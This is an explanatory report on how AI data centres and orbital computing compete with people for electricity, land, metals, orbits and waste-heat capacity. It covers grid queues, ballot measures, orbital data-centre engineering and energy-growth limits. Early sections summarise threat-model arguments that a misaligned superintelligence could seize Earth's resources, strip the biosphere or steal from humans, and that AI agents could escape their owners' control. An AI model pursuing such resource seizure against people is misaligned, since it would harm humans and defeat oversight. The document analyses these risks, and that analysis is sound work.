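# Competition for Physical Resources Between Humans and AI Systems as Computing and Robotics Expand into Space

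## What humans and AI systems could compete for

The data centres that house AI computing hardware take electricity, land, water and metals that households, farms and other industries also use. Several companies now want to use the space around Earth as well. In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI, and Elon Musk, who controls both, wrote that "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale" (Fortune, 2026). He was referring to orbital data centres, which are satellites or groups of satellites that carry AI computing hardware and run on their own solar power. If computing and robotics do spread beyond Earth, people and AI systems may come to want the same energy, matter and orbits. Whether they would then come into conflict depends on how much of these resources there is, how soon anyone can reach them, what goals the AI systems have, and what each side can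 do to the other.

### Two opposed claims

Some argue that space holds so many resources that AI systems would never need to use the ones humans live on. In a speech at the AI for Good Global Summit, reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said that most resources lie outside the thin film of the biosphere, and that AI systems will realize this and go there. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a pseudonymous forum post, predicts that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) will build its own economy in orbit and among the asteroids and leave the human economy alone, because Earth makes up only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass and fighting over it would use more resources than going elsewhere.

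The opposing argument is that growth starts on Earth and eventually exhausts any supply of resources. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that any steady growth in energy demand would eventually use all the sunlight that reaches Earth, then the last of the planet's fuels, then the Sun's entire output. At the recent growth rate of data centres, this would take decades or centuries, whereas slower growth would allow millennia. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company with an interest in the conclusion. The algebra is correct regardless, but it assumes that the growth rate never falls, and Nachtrieb and Smith list factors that could slow it, including higher electricity prices.

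The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose writers fear superintelligence, argues that an AI system's growth would start on Earth. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* says the system could use the oceans for cooling and rock for building probes, and that sparing them would slow it down. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that the biosphere stores energy, which an indifferent system could use to do whatever it was already going to do faster.

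These claims conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the total amount of resources and the other is about the order of events. A commenter on the *Economic Topology* post objected that, starting from Earth, resources in space are harder to get than resources on Earth. The author replied that they are not much harder to get, but conceded that the transition would be extremely dangerous and that the peaceful outcome would fail if the superintelligence ran short of resources early on. This is a large concession, because it means that even someone convinced of eventual abundance has to explain how humans get through the years before it is within reach.

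### Three contests

"Competition between humans and AI" can mean at least three different things, and they call for different evidence.

People compete with other people over resources for AI. A company that wants power for a data centre bids against a factory or a town, and the AI system is only what the company wants to run. This competition already exists on Earth, where data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith use this figure for AI, but it covers data centres of every kind. Similar competition has begun in space. *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes the United States and China converging on the lunar south pole, where there is water ice. Most of the literature on technological leads and races is about this kind of rivalry among states and firms.

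People could also compete with the owners of AI-run industry for land and energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how this might happen. Once AI and dexterous robots can replace almost all skilled labour, industry can extract materials and build factories without waiting for workers. The machines in this scenario obey their owners, but most other people can no longer sell their labour, while the owners keep buying both land and energy. The paper lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and races to seize resources beyond Earth, as dangers separate from takeover by AI. No such industry exists yet. Today's data-centre companies and robot makers still depend on human builders, miners and customers, though their purchases already show how a well-funded buyer can push up prices.

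People could also compete with AI agents that have aims of their own. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. According to the school of thought that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises, most goals that a superintelligence might have would require control of abundant energy and computing infrastructure, so it might cover the planet with data centres and, if it needed more, capture the Sun's light. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* points out that even an AI interested only in digital things would need matter to build processors, energy to run them and something to cool them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned and acquisitive superintelligence that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. The evidence for such competition over energy, land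 and orbits is still only argument and modelling, and no AI agent holds a power station, a mine or a satellite on its own account.

The distinction affects how disputes can be settled. Two companies that quarrel over a grid connection answer to the same regulator and courts, so a rule or a tax can settle the matter. An AI agent outside human control may answer to neither. A contest between companies can also turn into a contest with AI agents, because owners who run an industry through agents control it only as long as the agents obey them.

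### Scarcity and rivalry

Economists call a resource scarce if people would want more of it than there is if it were free. A resource is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others. A kilowatt-hour is rival even when electricity is plentiful, because two users cannot both consume it, whereas any number of people can use a mathematical proof at once. Nearly everything that AI hardware consumes is rival. Some units of a resource are always easier to get than others, so a large total does not by itself make each unit less worth competing for.

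Humans and AI systems could compete for copper that is cheap to extract. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers increasing the world's energy supply a hundredfold with solar panels on 2% of the ocean surface, and estimates that this would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper. Known reserves, other discovered deposits and estimated undiscovered deposits total roughly 6.6 billion tonnes. The continental crust contains thousands of times more copper than the project would need, but its average concentration is about 0.006%, and nobody can extract it from ordinary rock at a profit. Anyone building the project quickly would therefore compete for the existing mines with everyone else who needs wiring.

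The paper's view is more hopeful. It finds hardly any case of people using up all the reserves of a valuable mineral, because extraction methods have kept pace with demand. That record deserves weight, but it comes from an economy that grew by a few per cent a year. Much faster growth would give miners less time to adapt, while better AI might give them better methods. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

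Distance, like low ore grade, makes a resource harder to obtain. Li and colleagues identify the cost of launching equipment as the main barrier to large-scale mining in space, which they say remains a "formidable challenge." Metal in asteroids therefore does little to relieve a shortage on Earth this decade. Timing also matters, because anyone who wants to build in space must first use energy and metal from Earth to make the rockets and robots.

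A party that seizes a nearby resource therefore saves only the extra cost and delay of going to the next best source. When that saving is small, the party gains little, but the other side can lose far more. For example, seizing farmland could save a machine industry a few months while depriving a country of its food supply.

### The inventory

The table gives the main stocks and flows. Energy is in exajoules (EJ), each a billion billion joules. Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel nuclear fusion, which no commercial power station yet uses. The comparisons are simple arithmetic on the amounts.

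| Resource | Amount | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | about 633 EJ a year | a steady 20 million megawatts | Nachtrieb and Smith |
| Coal, oil, natural gas and uranium | about 644,000 EJ in total | about 1,000 years of present use | Nachtrieb and Smith |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 15.8 trillion EJ in total | about 25 billion years of present use | Nachtrieb and Smith |
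| Sunlight reaching Earth | 5.47 million EJ a year | about 8,600 times present use; 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output | Nachtrieb and Smith |
| The Sun's total output | 12 million billion EJ a year | about 19 trillion times present use | Nachtrieb and Smith |
| Asteroid belt | about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 0.04% of Earth's mass | Standard astronomical value |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 1.2% of Earth's mass | Standard astronomical value |
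| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 5.5% of Earth's mass | Standard astronomical value |

Energy use on this scale is usually measured with the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilisation can use all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation that of its star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. Humanity has not reached Type I, and uses energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Universe Today reports that Musk has called a constellation of a million orbital data centres a first step towards Type II. SpaceX gives the average computing load of its planned AI satellite as 120 kilowatts, so a million of them would use just under 4 EJ a year. That is about 0.6% of present human energy use and about three parts in ten million billion of the Sun's output.

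A civilisation that wanted the rest of the Sun's output would need a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the star. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested the idea in 1960. A solid shell would be unstable, so a practical version would use separate satellites, which could beam their power elsewhere or use it to run computers on board. A complete swarm would also block the light that now falls on Earth, unless its builders left a gap.

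A swarm of solar collectors would run out of building material before it ran out of sunlight. Capturing all the Sun's light at Earth's distance would take about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres of collector. Spread over that area, the asteroid belt would provide less than 9 grams per square metre, around a tenth of the weight of office paper. The Moon would provide about 260 grams and Mercury about 1.2 kilograms, or nearly 8 kilograms if the swarm were built at Mercury's smaller orbit. The asteroids are therefore a modest source by this measure, although they feature prominently in discussions of abundance. Mercury could supply far more, and nobody lives there, which gives some support to the claim that a builder could leave Earth alone.

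Nobody could launch that much hardware from Earth, so plans on this scale assume a self-replicating industry, meaning a set of machines that can mine, refine, manufacture and assemble more machines of the same kind. Such an industry doubles in size at regular intervals for as long as materials and energy last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this growth would continue until natural resources ran short. If so, self-replication would make resources matter more, because it would remove the labour shortage that has limited industry until now.

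Humans and AI systems could also compete over waste heat, because Earth can tolerate only so much and whatever one side releases leaves less room for the other. Every machine turns the energy it uses into heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it gets warmer. Nachtrieb and Smith place the outer limit at about 22,000 times present energy use, when Earth would have to reach the boiling point of water to radiate the heat away. People would be in difficulty long before that. By the same physical law, extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, or about 60 times present energy use, would raise the temperature by roughly 0.6 °C before any knock-on effects in the climate. Discovering new fuel would not increase the amount of heat that Earth can tolerate. Fusion plants and power beamed down from orbit would both add heat, while solar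 panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway.

A satellite has to carry radiators to shed its heat, although SpaceX advertises that heat "radiates freely" in orbit, without chillers or cooling towers. An ideal flat plate at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each face. A satellite with a heat load of 120 kilowatts therefore needs at least 130 square metres of plate radiating from both faces, and more once the plate absorbs heat from the Sun and Earth.

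Orbits are also rival, because two satellites cannot safely share a path at the same moment and the debris from one collision endangers everything that crosses it. How many satellites a given band can hold depends on their spacing, their ability to manoeuvre and the amount of debris, so no single number belongs in the table. SpaceX plans to put its AI satellites in sun-synchronous orbit. The plane of this orbit turns through the year in step with the Sun and can keep a satellite in almost constant light, which makes it attractive to operators of orbital data centres. Orbits around the Sun have far more room, but a radio signal takes 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, which is too long for customers who expect an answer in seconds. Companies that sell computing to people on Earth will therefore want nearby orbits, while an AI agent with no customers on Earth would not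 need to stay close.

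## Electricity, land and orbits: the competition that exists now

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average draw of 55 gigawatts (GW). That was 17% more than the roughly 415 TWh used in 2024, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The central projection in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* is 950 TWh in 2030, or growth of about 14% a year. The agency expects consumption by data centres that specialise in AI to triple over the same period. Each AI task needs less energy than before, but more people are using AI, and AI agents are among the most energy-intensive uses.

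Even in 2030 data centres would use only about 3% of the world's electricity, double their present share, but the new demand is concentrated in clusters, so its effects are mostly local. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) cites estimates that the average load of American data centres will rise from 20 GW in 2023 to between 37 and 66 GW in 2028. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argues that the usual shortage is of grid connections, transmission lines and power stations that can deliver at the busiest hour, and seldom of annual energy. A county can therefore run out of electrical capacity even when the country as a whole has plenty.

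Whether households pay more depends largely on who pays for the new equipment. A grid has large fixed costs, so a new customer that uses spare capacity can lower everyone else's bills by paying part of those costs. A customer that needs new lines and power stations raises other customers' bills unless it pays for them itself, and if demand outgrows supply before they are built, wholesale prices rise for everyone. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) attributes part of a nationwide surge in utility prices to data centres but gives no figures. A national rise in bills is weak evidence for this, since fuel prices, storm damage and the replacement of old lines also raise bills. The claim is more plausible for regions where demand is growing faster than new supply can be built. Households can even pay for data centres that never open. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center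 Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* notes that speculative requests for power distort grid planning and shift costs onto other users.

### Grid queues and ballots

Texas has the fastest-growing data-centre market in the United States. On 3 August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, the operator of its main grid, to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited every project in the queue. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that ERCOT then had connection requests for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand, set twelve days before the order, was 91 GW. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) counts more than 1,800 projects waiting.

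Much of this demand isn't real. Data centres in the Texas queue alone requested nearly eight times the average power drawn by all the world's data centres in 2025. The audit should help expose the weaker projects because it covers each developer's finances, owners, water use and own power sources. But Abbott set no end date and published no standard for passing, so funded projects wait alongside speculative ones. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the pause may not apply to sites that generate all their own power and stay off the ERCOT grid. That gives developers a reason to build private power stations. They also can't count on a friendlier governor, since Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*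 (2026).

Voters elsewhere went further in the same elections. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Other trackers give totals of up to 45. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected a proposal to require public hearings on large industrial projects. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% of the vote.

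Many of the measures that Capital B describes as bans and halts were narrower than that. Some last only 180 days. The most common kind in the Midwest was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. The IEA puts a traditional data centre at 10 to 25 megawatts and a large AI one at more than 100, so a town with such a cap can allow traditional data centres while refusing large AI ones. The limits also help companies that already have permits and power, because they face less new competition and can charge higher rents for their sites.

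All these disputes are between people, and the people who object have real power. A large data centre needs land, and its operator usually wants a grid connection too, so a council or regulator can block it. But councils and regulators can't stop AI computing altogether. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* argues that electricity on Earth is not a fundamental limit, since makers of gas turbines can expand and companies can pay more to leave the grid and use their own mix of gas, solar panels and batteries. This weakens the claim that AI has to leave Earth to keep growing. It also helps to explain why orbit attracts investors, because a company that has to build its own power supply anyway can look for a site without neighbours.

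### How an orbital data centre works

A rocket first carries the folded satellites to low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up. SpaceX has told the American regulator that it will release its satellites below their final orbit and raise them only after checking that they work. The preferred orbit is the version of the sun-synchronous orbit, described earlier, that follows the line between day and night. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design from Google's Project Suncatcher, which uses this orbit. A solar panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at a middle latitude on the ground, and the satellite needs few batteries.

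The power goes to AI chips, which have to survive radiation. Radiation-hardened chips are slow and several generations behind, so Google tested its ordinary ones in a proton beam. A shielded chip in the planned orbit would absorb a radiation dose of about 750 rad over five years. In the test, the chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, but the researchers saw no permanent failure from the accumulated dose up to 15,000 rad. Radiation also corrupts calculations without warning. The researchers estimate about one such error per three million user requests, which they consider probably acceptable. They leave open whether the chips would also work for training models, where an unnoticed error could spread.

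Pipes or pumped liquid carry the heat from the chips to the radiators, which are panels that face away from the Sun. The radiators give off the heat as infrared light because there is no air or water to carry it away.

Lasers link the satellites. A beam spreads as it travels, so satellites that exchange a lot of data have to fly close together. Google's example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, with neighbours roughly 100 to 200 metres apart. Commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Google wants about 10,000, and has so far sent 800 in one direction across a short gap on a laboratory bench. Results also have to reach the ground, by radio or by laser. Clouds can block a laser, so operators need receiving stations in several climates.

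The last step is replacing hardware that fails or wears out. No technician can swap a broken chip in orbit, so the simplest remedy is to launch spares from the start. The satellites last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere, so an operator would have to launch 200,000 a year, or nearly 550 a day, to keep a million working.

### The physics of one gigawatt

Sunlight near Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. A panel that turns 22% of it into electricity yields about 300 watts, so the array for a 1 GW data centre covers

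10⁹ W ÷ (0.22 × 1,361 W/m²) ≈ 3.3 million m², or 3.3 square kilometres.

The radiator follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, by which a surface at absolute temperature T gives off εσT⁴ watts per square metre. Here σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect one. At 330 kelvin (57 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each face sheds about 605 watts per square metre. A panel that radiates from both faces therefore sheds about 1.2 kilowatts per square metre, and 1 GW needs

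10⁹ W ÷ 1,210 W/m² ≈ 0.83 million m², or roughly 0.8 square kilometres of panel.

These are minimum figures. Turyshev calculates that a 1-megawatt system needs 5,640 square metres of solar array and 2,500 square metres of effective radiating area. Scaled up to 1 gigawatt, that is 5.6 and 2.5 square kilometres. The array has to be larger than the minimum because cells age, conversion wastes power and the spacecraft itself uses some of the electricity. The radiator has to be larger because it absorbs heat from its surroundings and other parts of the spacecraft block its view of space. If it absorbs 20% as much heat as it gives off, it needs 25% more area, and at 40% it needs 67% more.

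Hotter radiators can be smaller, since the heat radiated per unit of area rises with the fourth power of temperature. Raising the temperature from 350 to 385 kelvin cuts the area needed by almost a third. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow out of them, and they become less efficient and wear out sooner as they warm up.

SpaceX's satellite looks feasible by this test, at least at its average load. It would measure 70 to 75 metres across, with 110 square metres of two-sided radiator and a solar array that peaks at 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. To shed 120 kilowatts, SpaceX's stated average computing load, the radiator would have to run at about 48 °C. To shed 250 kilowatts, it would have to run at about 113 °C, which is too hot to cool most chips. The satellite presumably would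 not compute at 250 kilowatts for long, and on orbits that pass through Earth's shadow, part of the peak output would charge batteries.

Cooling is therefore physically possible but adds size and weight. Communication could be a harder problem, depending on the computing task. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) of Eindhoven University of Technology distinguishes training a model from inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. With some gains in efficiency, a single satellite could probably handle inference, but training a large model takes thousands of machines that must keep combining their results.

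Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks of chips in one building with 8,000 satellites of similar power. He calculates that 28,800 terabytes of data could pass each second between the two halves of the system in the building. With the lasers that SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites now carry, the figure in orbit is 2.25 terabytes if the satellites fly in a flat sheet and 10 if they form a cube. He concludes that training would cost at least a hundred times as much in orbit, but calls this a rough indication from a crude model. Links as fast as Google's would raise the orbital figures a hundredfold, though he expects the ground to keep its advantage because messages would still pass through many satellites. If he is right, companies could move some of the work of answering users into orbit but would keep using power and land on Earth to train their models.

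### What it would cost

Google's orbital cost figures cover only launch. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues based them on a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kilograms, generates an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At today's launch price of about $3,600 per kilogram, launching it costs $14,700 per kilowatt for each year of service. At $200 per kilogram, that falls to $810, which is within the $570 to $3,000 that American data centres pay for the electricity to run a kilowatt of equipment for a year. An operator would also have to pay for the satellite itself and for the chips, which it would need on the ground too.

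Google Research's summary, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, refers to the cost of "launching and operating" a data centre, although the calculation leaves out operating costs. Harper, in *The $200/kg Threshold*, dates the latest revision of the preprint to June 2026 and fairly points out that Google never claimed orbit would be cheaper overall.

The $200 price is also a projection, and it assumes that launch prices keep falling by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubles. To reach that price by around 2035, SpaceX would have to fly its Starship rocket about 1,800 times, an average of 180 flights a year.

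Estimates of the launch cost also differ because engineers disagree about how much an orbital data centre would weigh. The table shows the cost for 1 GW at three different mass figures. The Starlink satellite in the middle row carries no AI chips, so a data centre built the same way would be heavier.

| Basis | Mass per kilowatt | Mass of 1 GW | Launch at $3,600 per kg | Launch at $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
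| Musk's claim, quoted by van Berkel | 10 kg | 10,000 tonnes | $36 billion | $2 billion |
| Starlink satellite, from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | about 20.5 kg | 20,500 tonnes | $74 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Turyshev's reference value | about 40 kg | 40,000 tonnes | $144 billion | $8 billion |

By van Berkel's figures, a 1 GW data centre on the ground costs $35–60 billion to build, including chips, and about $1 billion a year to run, of which $0.6 billion is energy. Free sunlight in orbit would save about $3 billion over five years, which would not cover the launch at Turyshev's mass figure and the price Google hopes for. Any further saving would have to come from avoiding buildings, substations, cooling plant and years of waiting for permits.

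Turyshev estimates how much an operator could spend on infrastructure in orbit before it cost more than the equivalent on the ground. For a spacecraft with a mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, he puts the limit at $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, covering both construction and launch. A Falcon 9 launch alone now costs between 3.4 and 13.5 times that. He sees better early prospects for satellites that process data already in space, such as images of Earth, because they avoid sending all of it to the ground.

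### Timetables and permits

In the announcement that xAI was joining SpaceX, Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years. He also described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, enough to add 100 GW of computing annually. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Blue Origin, said in October 2025 that gigawatt data centres would be built in space within 10 to 20 years. Van Berkel considers cost-effective training in orbit within two or three years "not credible" and thinks even ten years is optimistic, but he finds inference in orbit promising. Bain & Company's *orbital data centers beyond the grid* forecasts that the industry will begin to grow in the early 2030s.

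SpaceX's statements to investors are more careful than its chief executive's. In a May 2026 filing with the American securities regulator, the company warned that the timeline for 100 GW a year depends on unproven innovations and "may be difficult or impossible to determine." According to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, it expects to begin deploying AI satellites as early as 2028. The systems flown so far are tiny by comparison. Bain credits the start-up Starcloud with demonstrating computing in orbit in 2025, and Google proposes its first launches for 2027.

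Companies have applied to launch far more data centre satellites than they have built. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses satellite radio, for permission to launch up to a million. Starcloud has applied for up to 88,000 and Blue Origin for 51,600, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). The FCC approved SpaceX's plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026, over petitions from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Amazon's objections should be discounted somewhat because it competes with SpaceX, but the astronomers have no such interest. Blue Origin was still waiting for its own permit, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX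 Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

The permit covers only radio links for backup, emergencies and control of the satellites, which would send most of their data by laser. SpaceX may use altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, but must file more documents before exceeding the debris conditions the FCC has accepted, which is mainly an issue for satellites above 600 kilometres. It must have one satellite working by November 2033, 10% of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by November 2040, or it could lose the authorisation. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* sets out these terms.

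A million of these satellites would draw 120 GW at their average load, about twice the average draw of all data centres in 2025 and slightly more than the IEA projects for 2030. But if SpaceX had 100,000 of them running in 2035, they would draw only 12 GW, less than a quarter of the growth in data centre demand that the IEA expects on the ground between 2025 and 2030. So the satellites will do little to ease the disputes in Texas or Ohio this decade.

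### What becomes scarce in orbit

A computer in orbit uses no farmland, river water or grid connection, and it radiates its heat into space. But its operator needs other resources that are plentiful today only because few people use them.

Safe room in the useful orbits is one of the contested resources. About 17,000 satellites now work in orbit around Earth, and Starmind alone would multiply that number by almost 60. If a million satellites were spread evenly between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, each would have a cube of space 68 kilometres on a side. A satellite moving at about 7.5 kilometres per second would cross that distance in nine seconds. By a rough calculation, if the satellites were the size of Starmind's and moved at random through the band, each would collide with another within about a year.

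Operators prevent this by flying satellites in orderly planes and steering them around one another, but a dead satellite can't steer. If 1% of a million satellites failed in orbit, there would be 10,000 dead ones, more than half the number of satellites working today. At 500 kilometres, the thin upper air drags a dead satellite down within years, but higher up it can stay for decades or centuries. Fragments from one collision can cause others, in a cascade called the Kessler syndrome. The damage would affect everyone who uses the same orbital shell (a band of altitude), including operators who had done nothing wrong.

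Radio spectrum is less of a problem for orbital data centres than for internet satellites, because lasers carry most of the traffic. Starmind's permit covers two bands, 18.8–19.3 and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz, on condition that it causes no harmful interference to other operators. Satellites also emit unintended, unlicensed radio noise, which astronomers using LOFAR, a European radio telescope, have detected from Starlink satellites. Van Berkel warns that each orbital data centre would radiate about 100 kilowatts of waste heat as infrared. Sunlight reflected from its panels would also brighten the night sky. Astronomers cannot bid for a dark sky, so its loss doesn't appear in anyone's costs.

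American government scientists simulated the effect on the upper atmosphere of 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year. In the simulation, the satellites' aluminium formed fine oxide particles that collected there and changed temperatures by as much as 1.5 °C. Replacing a fifth of Starmind every year would mean burning up about 240,000 tonnes of satellites by Musk's figure for mass, or 960,000 by Turyshev's. These amounts are 24 and 96 times what the scientists modelled, though the effects may not grow in proportion. SpaceX (2026) argued to the FCC that it need not conduct an environmental review, because other federal agencies already oversee the relevant activities.

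The people harmed by this use of orbit have less power to stop it than the voters of Urbana. A town can refuse a building on its own land, but nobody lives in an orbital shell 600 kilometres up, and objectors had to petition an agency of one country, which turned them down. New Atlas lists avoiding local zoning and permit battles among the plan's attractions. Ownership rules determine how far a permit to use an orbit gives its holder lasting control of it.

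Launch capacity may well be the tightest limit for the next ten years. If each rocket carried 200 tonnes, replacing Starmind's satellites would take about 1,200 Starship flights a year using Musk's figure for their mass, or 4,800 using Turyshev's. Google's researchers describe SpaceX as having a near-monopoly on launch, with margins that may reach 75%. Most companies that want computing in orbit would therefore have to buy flights from a competitor that would also be using its rockets for its own satellites. An orbital data centre stops working after about five years without replacement satellites, so the people who run the factories and launch pads on Earth will decide whether it keeps running, unless machines learn to build replacements in space.

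## How steady growth uses up a planet's energy

Queues for grid connections, permits and rockets limit how much energy AI systems can use in the next ten years. Over a century or more, the limits are physical, because Earth receives a fixed amount of sunlight and can shed only a limited amount of heat. In April 2026 Nachtrieb and Smith, who work at MIT's Sloan business school and at Blue Origin, published a simple model of how soon steady growth would reach those limits.

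### From a growth rate to a date

The model starts with demand that grows by the same proportion every year:

D(t) = D(0) · exp(rt)

Here D(0) is present energy demand, 633 EJ a year, t is the number of years from now, and r is the growth rate, so 3% growth means r = 0.03. A ceiling, C, is the most energy per year that a source can supply or that the planet can tolerate. Demand reaches it when D(0) · exp(rt) = C. Dividing both sides by D(0) and taking logarithms gives

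t = k/r, where k = ln(C/D(0)).

k depends only on the ratio of the ceiling to present demand. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about 8,600 times present demand, and the natural logarithm of 8,600 is 9.1. At 3% growth a year, demand would therefore match that sunlight in 9.1/0.03, or about 300, years.

| Ceiling | k | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 9.1 | 907 | 302 | 60 |
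| Waste heat that brings Earth to 100 °C, by Nachtrieb and Smith's method | 10.0 | 998 | 333 | 67 |
| The Sun's entire output | 30.6 | 3,057 | 1,019 | 204 |

In 1964, Kardashev assumed that energy use would grow by 1% a year. World energy use has grown by about 2.1% a year since then, and the electricity demand of data centres has grown by about 15% a year over the last five years. Nachtrieb and Smith also extend the calculation to the galaxy, where the speed of light limits how fast anyone could reach new stars.

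Because k is a logarithm, a larger resource delays the limit by surprisingly little. Doubling any ceiling postpones the date by the time demand takes to double, which is 69 years at 1% growth but less than five at 15%. The Sun's output is more than two billion times what reaches Earth, yet capturing all of it would allow only 143 more years of growth at 15%. The limit can also be close while energy still seems abundant. At 15% growth, half of the ceiling is still unused less than five years before demand reaches it.

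A stock of fuel runs out when total consumption reaches its size, so the formula changes slightly, but the effect is the same. Earth's coal, oil, gas and uranium, enough for about 1,000 years at present use, would last 115 years at 3% growth and 34 years at 15%. The oceans' deuterium, enough for 25 billion years at present use, would last 147 years at 15% growth.

On Earth, however, heat would stop growth long before the deuterium ran out. If growth continued, power stations would use about a seventh of the original stock in the last year and release more than 100,000 times the heat that Nachtrieb and Smith give as the boiling limit. Their computer simulation nevertheless lets supply rise with demand until the deuterium is gone in 2200.

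### The waste-heat limit

Earth's temperature stays steady when the planet radiates as much energy into space as it gains. It gains about 3.83 million EJ a year from the sunlight it absorbs, plus the heat that people and machines release, whether from coal or fusion.

Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a 1% rise in temperature lets a planet shed about 4% more heat. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin (−18 °C). Warming it by 3 °C is a rise of about 1.2%, which takes about 4.7% more heat:

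0.047 × 3.83 million EJ ≈ 180,000 EJ a year.

That is roughly 284 times present energy use, so k is about 5.65. At 15% growth from today's total, demand would reach this threshold in about 38 years, nearly three decades before the boiling limit in the table. The 3 °C would add to the warming from greenhouse gases.

This calculation leaves out feedbacks, most of which add to the warming, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. By the usual central estimate, doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C. If waste heat has a similar effect, 64,000 EJ a year would cause the same warming, and growth of 15% a year would reach that level in about 31 years.

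Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, based their thresholds on what living things can tolerate. They cite ecological modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. Their upper threshold is a surface temperature of about 57 °C, at which a planet can begin to lose its water to space. They find that 1% annual growth in energy use makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years, counting from the start of industrial growth around 1800. The table applies their thresholds to present energy use. Every row except the first uses their formula, which starts from the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C).

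| Warming from waste heat alone | Heat released a year | k | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 180,000 EJ | 5.65 | 565 | 188 | 38 |
| 6 °C, possible collapse of biodiversity | 330,000 EJ | 6.25 | 625 | 208 | 42 |
| 42 °C, loss of water to space | 2.8 million EJ | 8.4 | 839 | 280 | 56 |
| 85 °C, water boils at the surface | 6.9 million EJ | 9.3 | 930 | 310 | 62 |

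The last row differs from Nachtrieb and Smith's boiling limit because they mix two temperatures. They start from 255 kelvin, Earth's temperature as seen from space, but end at 373 kelvin at the surface, which greenhouse gases keep warmer. Starting from the actual surface temperature halves the limit, from about 22,000 to 11,000 times present energy use. Correcting the error only slightly shortens the time to reach the limit, from 67 to 62 years at 15% growth.

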